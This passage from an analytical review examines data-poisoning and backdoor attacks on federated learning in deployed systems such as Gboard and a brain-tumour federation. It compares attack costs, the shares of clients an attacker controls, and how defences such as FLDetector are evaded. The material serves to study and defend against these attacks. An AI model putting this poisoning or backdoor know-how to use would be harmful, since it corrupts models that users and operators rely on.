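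An attacker therefore can't adapt its text to the model during training. The strongest data-poisoning attacks by Bouaziz's group and by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi require this. The situation is closer to the one in the proofs by Boudou and colleagues, where datasets are fixed. The attacker can still study the previous keyboard model on its own phone and prepare false text for the next one. Daly and colleagues designed the system for privacy and efficiency, and mention poisoning only when they describe Intel's OpenFL.

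The change also reduced skew in the training data. Under the old system, a Japanese model took 38 days to train and used data from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The server was more likely to select phones that were available often or when few others were, so their owners' typing had more influence on the model. The new system gave all 17.8 million uploads an equal chance to contribute.

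Before launching a new model, Google tests it on users. One comparison had 3.5 million devices in each group and measured, among other things, typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions. Such a test would expose a model that attackers had ruined, but it would probably miss a backdoor like the one that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted in a word predictor.

### Private statistics at Apple and Google

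*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple, describes a design that deals more directly with hostile devices. It uses Prio with two servers and anonymous tokens that limit each device to one contribution per collection. The servers could also reject a batch if contributions arrived at more than twice the expected rate, which might indicate an attacker with many devices.

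The servers can also check a limit on each contribution's length, so a hacked phone can't ignore the limit, as it could in Gboard. The design still has Prio's limitations. False contributions of permitted length pass, and the result is correct only if both servers are honest. The design keeps few logs, which Talwar and colleagues admit may make the system harder to debug. Their paper proposes an architecture, so it is not evidence of which of these checks Apple runs.

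Google's SafetyCore is an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how phones send encrypted statistics about how well SafetyCore's detectors work. Trusted hardware adds up the statistics without decrypting any individual contribution, so the data would stay private even if someone broke into the hardware. Google wants to use the totals to adjust the detectors, so enough false reports could make a detector too strict or too lax. The paper describes no check on what a phone contributes.

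The two Google systems allow different kinds of checks. In the new Gboard system, the program inside the trusted hardware can read each example, so Google could add a test for suspicious text without revealing the text to its staff. In the SafetyCore system, no program on the server can read an individual contribution, so any check would need a cryptographic proof from the phone.

### What the software platforms offer

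An organisation without Google's resources would probably start from existing software. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of 14 platforms. Six are only simulators for research. The table shows the eight that the paper classes as suitable for real deployments.

| Platform | Developer | Privacy techniques | Robust aggregation |
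|---|---|---|---|
| FATE | WeBank | Homomorphic encryption, MPC, secure aggregation | None listed |
| IBM FL | IBM | Differential privacy, homomorphic encryption, MPC, secure aggregation | Krum |
| MindsporeFL | Huawei | Differential privacy, MPC, secure aggregation, trusted hardware | None listed |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Differential privacy, homomorphic encryption, MPC | None listed |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | Homomorphic encryption, MPC | None listed |
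| FedScope | Alibaba | Differential privacy, homomorphic encryption | Krum, Bulyan and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Differential privacy, homomorphic encryption, MPC, secure aggregation | None listed |
| FedML | University of Southern California | Differential privacy, MPC, secure aggregation | None listed |

Bulyan combines trimming with repeated selection by a rule such as Krum. Three of the 14 platforms list a robust rule, and Flower is the only simulator among them. All 14 list at least one privacy technique, and ten list two or more.

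The comparison is incomplete. It lists only differential privacy for Google's TensorFlow Federated, but Zhang and colleagues cite a function in that software that combines differential privacy with secure aggregation. The comparison may also miss robust rules that some platforms have.

A feature list also does not show which features a deployment uses. Google had secure aggregation available in 2023, but Xu and colleagues report using it for only two of their language models. Some features are also hard to use together. IBM FL, for example, lists both Krum and ordinary secure aggregation, which are difficult to combine.

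The gap matters for finance, where federations often consist of a few competing institutions. FATE, which comes from a bank, offers three ways to hide data, but the comparison lists no robust aggregation rule for it. Banks may instead screen their partners through contracts or audits, which a comparison of platform features would not show.

### Wrong labels in a medical federation

The best-documented faults come from the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) initiative, which trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used data on 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*. They relied on encrypted connections, trusted hardware and sites they trusted. They also gave every site the same preprocessing software and an illustrated guide to outlining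 tumours to prevent mistakes.

Mistakes happened anyway. Each site kept a fifth of its cases out of training and used them to score the shared model. The organisers could find and correct a fault during training if it noticeably lowered the score for the whole federation. They found subtler faults only afterwards, by looking for sites where the model scored unusually low. At one of these, Site 48, the tumour outlines were wrong, and a small sample of scans the site had shared showed similar errors.

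The shared model kept improving despite Site 48's errors. Pati and colleagues suggest that the site did little harm because it had only 46 cases, less than 1% of the total. They do not know how much better the model would have been without the errors. A site with a tenth of the data, like each of the ten hospitals in the X-ray example, could have done more damage.

The organisers found the fault through validation scores, so hiding the updates would not have prevented the discovery. They might have missed it if the protocol had revealed only the average score across the federation. Site 48 had about nine of the federation's 1,043 validation cases. If the model's score on those nine was 0.4 too low, on a scale from 0 to 1, the federation's average fell by only about 0.003.

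Pati and colleagues recommend automatic alerts on each hospital's own computers when the model scores unusually low there. This would let the hospital check its records without revealing its score. But a low score doesn't prove that the labels are wrong. The model might also do badly at a children's hospital with accurate labels, so someone has to look at the scans. The method also depends on honest reporting, since a malicious site could report a normal score. A backdoor would not lower the score, so the alerts would miss it.

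A later study, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025), shows how common such errors can be. It describes a competition that tested tumour-outlining models at 32 institutions. Sixteen institutions later let the organisers see their test cases, 1,201 in all. One organiser reviewed them and found major errors in 125, or 10.4%. Some outlines were empty or extremely noisy, some scans were duplicates, and some had preprocessing faults, such as poor alignment or errors in removing the skull from the image. These were test data, not training data, but they came from the kind of hospitals that join medical federations.

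In 43 cases, annotators mistook blood for a part of the tumour, because both look bright on certain scans. The training data contains the same mistake. Robust aggregation cannot correct an error that many sites share, because it treats the majority as the standard.

Zenk and colleagues also tried a partly automatic check, ranking the cases by how well the hospital's outline matched that of a strong existing model. The worst-matching fifth, about 240 scans, contained 68 of the 125 major errors (54.4%), so a reviewer who looked only at those scans would miss the other 57. Each hospital could run this check on its own data, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. But it requires a good model from the start, and it would also flag correct outlines of unusual tumours.

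### Attacks that would leave no record

The faults at Site 48 and in the competition data were apparently honest mistakes. Pati and colleagues list poisoned updates among the threats to federated learning but report no such attack on their own federation.

A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against attacks that stop a model from working than against less visible ones, because engineers and users would soon notice the failure. When Xu and colleagues let the limit on update length adjust itself for a German keyboard model, the model made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds, and they could see this without inspecting any updates. An attack that ruined a widely used model in the same way would have been equally visible, although the operator might have blamed a software fault.

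A working backdoor causes no such failure. Even the errors at Site 48, which nobody was trying to hide, went unnoticed until training had ended. An operator who discovered a backdoor might also have commercial reasons not to report it. The lack of published cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor, but it doesn't suggest that someone has.

Tracing a backdoor to its source could also be impossible. If a user had found a planted suggestion in a 2023 Gboard model, Google would have had no stored updates to examine and no record of which phones had sent them.

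## Re-tests under realistic conditions and audits of the published evidence

Laboratory attacks on federated learning often succeed, yet operators have reported no attacks on deployed systems. Secrecy may explain part of this difference, and so may the way the experiments were designed. Many let the attacker control at least a fifth of the clients in a small federation, a share that would be very hard to reach among millions of phones. Many researchers have also tested defences only on easy data or against weak attacks. The literature may therefore overstate the danger in some settings and the protection in others.

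### The price of a large share

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case that researchers exaggerate the danger of poisoning. Earlier studies of attacks on the whole model typically simulated 50 to 100 clients and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so a 25% share would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and his co-authors, two of whom work at Google, consider 0.1% of clients a practical maximum for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phone's software.

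The argument is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hacked devices, or hide malicious code in a popular app. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million and 25% would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker would also have to evade Android's malware checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone with that much access could instead steal passwords or commit bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a larger share, but would probably control the server too. The argument applies better to criminals who want money than to a government that wants to influence what a keyboard suggests.

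They then simulated 34,000 clients holding handwritten characters, 1,000 holding CIFAR-10 photographs and 5,000 holding shopping records, and selected 25 or 50 clients per round. The table gives accuracy under plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
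| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The handwriting figures are uncertain because the paper gives different losses elsewhere, of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 points for model poisoning. The last column is also hard to interpret for CIFAR-10, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is only 0.1 clients.

Norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean all kept the accuracy loss to 1 point or less at these shares, and usually below 1 point even with 1% of clients compromised. In a 5,000-round test with 0.1% compromised, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping and not at all with the other two. Norm clipping takes far less computation, so Shejwalkar and colleagues question whether phone federations need anything more elaborate. Limiting each client to 100 times the average number of examples held by honest clients also made data poisoning almost harmless on the handwriting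 dataset and CIFAR-10. Without that limit, the strongest data poisoners trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while an honest client had about 20 to 50.

The result for plain averaging is weaker than it looks, because the researchers recorded the best accuracy that a model reached in any round. They note that one forged update can stop all further learning under plain averaging. In the handwriting test, 0.01% of clients is about three attackers, and the server selects one of them in roughly 0.5% of rounds. Over 500 rounds, the chance of selecting at least one is about 90%. The attack could then ruin the model, but the reported accuracy would still come from its best earlier round. This measure is useful only if the operator tests every new version and can return to the best one.

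Real rounds are also much larger. If 0.01% of phones are compromised and the server selects 6,500 at random, as in some of Gboard's training, about 48% of rounds include at least one compromised phone. Compromised phones would then take part too often for their rarity to protect a plain average. The server needs a limit on the length (norm) of each update that a compromised phone cannot bypass.

These experiments cover only attacks on overall accuracy. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

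In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the detection of spam text messages and Android malware, tasks in which attackers have an obvious motive. False data from up to 5% of clients lowered accuracy by at most 0.14%. Forged updates from up to 1% of clients lowered it by at most 1.52%, and the trimmed mean reduced the drop for the spam filter to 0.09%. Bi and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, although a spammer only needs to get certain messages through.

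### Fake clients

An attacker can avoid the cost of breaking into real clients by enrolling fake ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) assumes that control of a hacked device, such as a traffic camera, costs $1, and that one such device in 100 already runs the target application and holds real data for it. A compromised client therefore costs $100, while a fake client costs $1 because any device can run the application without real data. In a mixed attack, the attacker compromises a few real clients and uses their data to generate imitation data for the fake ones.

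The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers make up 10% of about 1,000 clients.

| Attack | Cost | Norm clipping | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.9% | 76.1% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| 112 fake clients | $112 | 52.5% | 49.0% | 43.9% | 82.1% |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% | 33.5% | 27.9% | 35.7% |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 41.7% | 33.1% | 27.8% | 34.2% |

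The mixed attack did nearly as much damage as the fully compromised one for a twentieth of the price. Multi-Krum excluded simple fake clients but not those with realistic data. Norm clipping was enough when 1% of clients were malicious but failed at 10%, partly because a fixed limit becomes looser as honest updates shrink. The damage again depended on the task. On handwriting from 3,400 people, 378 fake clients lowered accuracy with median aggregation only from 84.3% to 81.8%.

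The prices are assumptions, and the total cost grows with the number of clients. To control 10% of clients, an attacker needs one fake for every nine honest ones, or about 1.1 million fakes in a service with 10 million phones. Mozaffari and colleagues also accept that attackers can't enrol that many in Gboard or Siri, which check for fakes. Smaller applications built on third-party software may have no such check. For them, 0.01% is not a realistic ceiling on the share of malicious clients, and verifying that each client is genuine may help more than a better aggregation rule.

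### Random selection

Many experiments also let attackers join every round, or a fixed series of rounds, whereas a real server usually selects clients at random. Chen and colleagues give the example of a server that selects ten of 100 clients for each round. They put an attacker's chance of being selected in five consecutive rounds at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and call it "almost impossible".

The figure is correct for one particular client, but an attacker with several clients needs only one of them in each round. If $a$ of the 100 clients are malicious, the server selects at least one with probability

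$$p = 1 - \binom{100-a}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10}$$

and the chance for five given rounds in a row is $p^5$. The attacker doesn't have to choose the five rounds in advance either. On average, the first run of five is complete after $(p^{-5} - 1)/(1 - p)$ rounds.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Rounds with at least one | Five given rounds in a row | Average wait for a run of five |
|---|---|---|---|
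| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | About 111,000 rounds |
| 3 | 27% | 0.15% | About 900 rounds |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% | About 135 rounds |
| 7 | 53% | 4.3% | About 48 rounds |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | About 20 rounds |

Chen and colleagues consider a malicious share of 1% to 10% of clients realistic, and they trained their models for 500 or 2,000 rounds. At 10%, an attacker could expect many runs of five consecutive rounds with at least one malicious client selected. Random selection protects well against a single malicious client but poorly against ten working together.

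Their experiments are better evidence than this example. They tested up to six backdoor attacks on each of six datasets, using FedAvg with no defence. In the "ideal" version, clients generally had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the "practical" version, clients' label mixes came from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.9, slower devices did less training, and some clients lost their connection before they could report.

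Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended on the task:

- On Texas hospital discharge records, edge-case backdoors still worked well, but the other three attacks tested had much lower success rates at every share of malicious clients.
- On shopping records, the distributed attack did well at one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice.
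- On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

More malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Realistic conditions thus made backdoors less dependable without removing the danger.

Chen and colleagues changed data, device speed and connections together, so their comparison does not show which condition mattered most. Their threat model also excludes enlarged updates, which the 2018 attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues relied on, so that attack's poor results may be partly due to this exclusion. Chen and colleagues leave out details such as the triggers and the share of poisoned examples, which makes the results hard to reproduce. They report no results for attacks on overall accuracy.

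They also propose a measure that is useful for any backdoor test. They report the average and standard deviation of the success rate over the last 10% of rounds, instead of the rate in the final round. Suppose a backdoor works on every triggered input in half of those rounds and on none in the other half. The average is 50% and the standard deviation 50 points, but the final round alone would give either 100% or 0%.

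### Six weaknesses in tests of defences

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers that propose defences and identifies six common weaknesses in how those defences were tested.

| Weakness | How common | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | About 30% relied solely on MNIST digits | Attacks barely affect MNIST, whatever the defence |
| Evenly mixed data | About 50% | Honest updates are similar, so malicious ones stand out |
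| Slow training | About 40% had clients send a single gradient per round | Attackers get many more rounds |
| Small federations only | 76% | Some defences cannot work when clients rarely take part |
| Simplistic attacks | About 40% | Random noise or flipped labels are easier to withstand |
| Only overall accuracy | 96% | It hides harm to particular clients or classes |

To measure the effect of these choices, Khan and colleagues re-tested three defences, usually with 20% of the clients malicious. With the *trimmed mean* and FedAvg, an attack reduced accuracy by less than 1 point on MNIST but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. Attacks also did more damage when the data was more skewed. On Fashion-MNIST, lowering the Dirichlet parameter from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced accuracy only from 88% to 86% without an attack, but from 80% to 59% with one. A stronger attack reduced it to 51%.

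*FLDetector* predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients that deviate too far. It made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, even after Khan and colleagues added small errors to the data. On naturally divided handwriting data, however, it missed every attacker. Khan and colleagues then used knowledge of the detector to design an attack. In one MNIST test with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, FLDetector missed all the attackers and removed 45% of the honest clients. That leaves 44 honest clients and 20 attackers, so the defence would raise the attackers' share from 20% to 31%.

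*FedRecover* is a method for repairing a model after an attack by using stored updates to estimate what honest training would have produced. On MNIST it raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%, but on handwriting and CIFAR-10 it ended 11 and 19 points short of the original accuracy. In one comparison using the same amount of communication, retraining from scratch with only the honest clients reached about 80%, while FedRecover reached 76%. FedRecover also works only after someone has identified the attackers. When 30% of attackers escaped detection and 30% of honest clients were wrongly excluded, it reached only 67%, compared with 82% without an attack.

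Slow training distorts the evidence in the other direction, making attacks look more harmful and defences more necessary. On MNIST, an attack on a slower training method lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. With FedAvg, which needed only 50 rounds, the same attack lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%.

Overall accuracy can rise when a model gets worse for most classes. Khan and colleagues made one CIFAR-10 class ten times as common as each of the others. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, up from 43% with balanced classes, but accuracy averaged over the ten classes was 27%.

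Their largest test supports the view that phone federations are hard to disrupt. It treated 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow as clients and selected 50 per round. Plain averaging withstood the attack as long as fewer than 5% of clients were malicious. Rare selection of attackers cannot explain this, because even if only 2% of clients were malicious, about 64% of rounds would include at least one. A single client can force a plain average to any value, so the attackers' updates were probably moderate in size. The server's Adam optimizer may also have weakened the attack. The result therefore shows that this attack was weak in this set-up, but it doesn't establish that plain averaging is safe.

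Research on backdoors has similar problems. *BackFed* (2025), a backdoor benchmark, lists studies that used Dirichlet parameters of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and others that differ on whether malicious clients share a dataset. It also reports programming errors that make some results unreliable. The audit of distributed backdoors found the same lack of matched comparisons. In the benchmark of 17 defences, a change in local training alone changed the ranking.

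These criticisms are not fully independent, because Amir Houmansadr co-authored *Back to the Drawing Board*, *Fake or Compromised?* and *Decoding FL Defenses*. However, anyone can check the dataset and attack counts against the 50 papers.

### Federations of a few institutions

The argument for worrying less about these threats relies mostly on the large size of phone federations, and little of it applies to a federation of ten hospitals. The table compares four settings with equally weighted clients.

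| Federation | Malicious share | Rounds with a malicious client | Weight of one client in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting test, 50 of 34,000 clients per round | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Phone keyboard, 6,500 of many millions per round | 0.01% | 48% | 0.015% |
| Chen and colleagues' test, 10 of 100 clients per round | 10% | 67% | 10% |
| Ten hospitals, all in every round | 10% | 100% | 10% |

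A single malicious hospital is certain to get five rounds in a row, and a limit on the length of updates protects less because each hospital has much more weight than a phone.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider forged updates unrealistic in federations of institutions, because banks and hospitals sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, and an intruder would have to stay in their systems throughout training. They therefore tested only false data from a small share of the institutions' customers or patients. This had almost no effect, whether the false data came from a few of the 50 institutions or from all of them. The test does not cover a hospital whose entire dataset has swapped labels, or one where an employee wants to plant a backdoor. A contract may deter the employee, but it would not have prevented the honest errors at Site 48 in the brain tumour federation.

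Two attackers in a federation of ten hospitals make up 20% of the clients, a share that seems unrealistically high for phones. Laboratory results at that share are therefore more relevant to small federations than to phone keyboards, a common motivating example. Khan and colleagues' findings on skew, strong attacks and individual clients also apply to small federations. FLDetector and FedRecover are more practical here because every hospital takes part in every round, but both need each hospital's past updates, which secure aggregation hides.

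The weaknesses in past studies suggest what a sound test should report:

- the number of clients in the federation and in each round, how the server selects them, and how many malicious clients a typical round includes
- what the attacker knows, what its share would cost, and how the defence performs against an attack designed to defeat it
- results on naturally divided data and on at least one task harder than MNIST
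- accuracy and attack success over the last part of training, with the variation between rounds and between repeated runs
- accuracy for each client and class, and how often the defence rejects each honest client
- a run without an attack, and a run without the attacker's clients, to separate the harm done by bad updates from the loss of good data
- whether the server must see individual updates.

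*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) concerns federations in which each party holds different information about the same people. It also recommends testing with different numbers of parties and with several attackers whose aims may conflict. A test of a ten-hospital federation should also make each hospital the attacker in turn, because the harm can depend on which patients' data the attacker holds.
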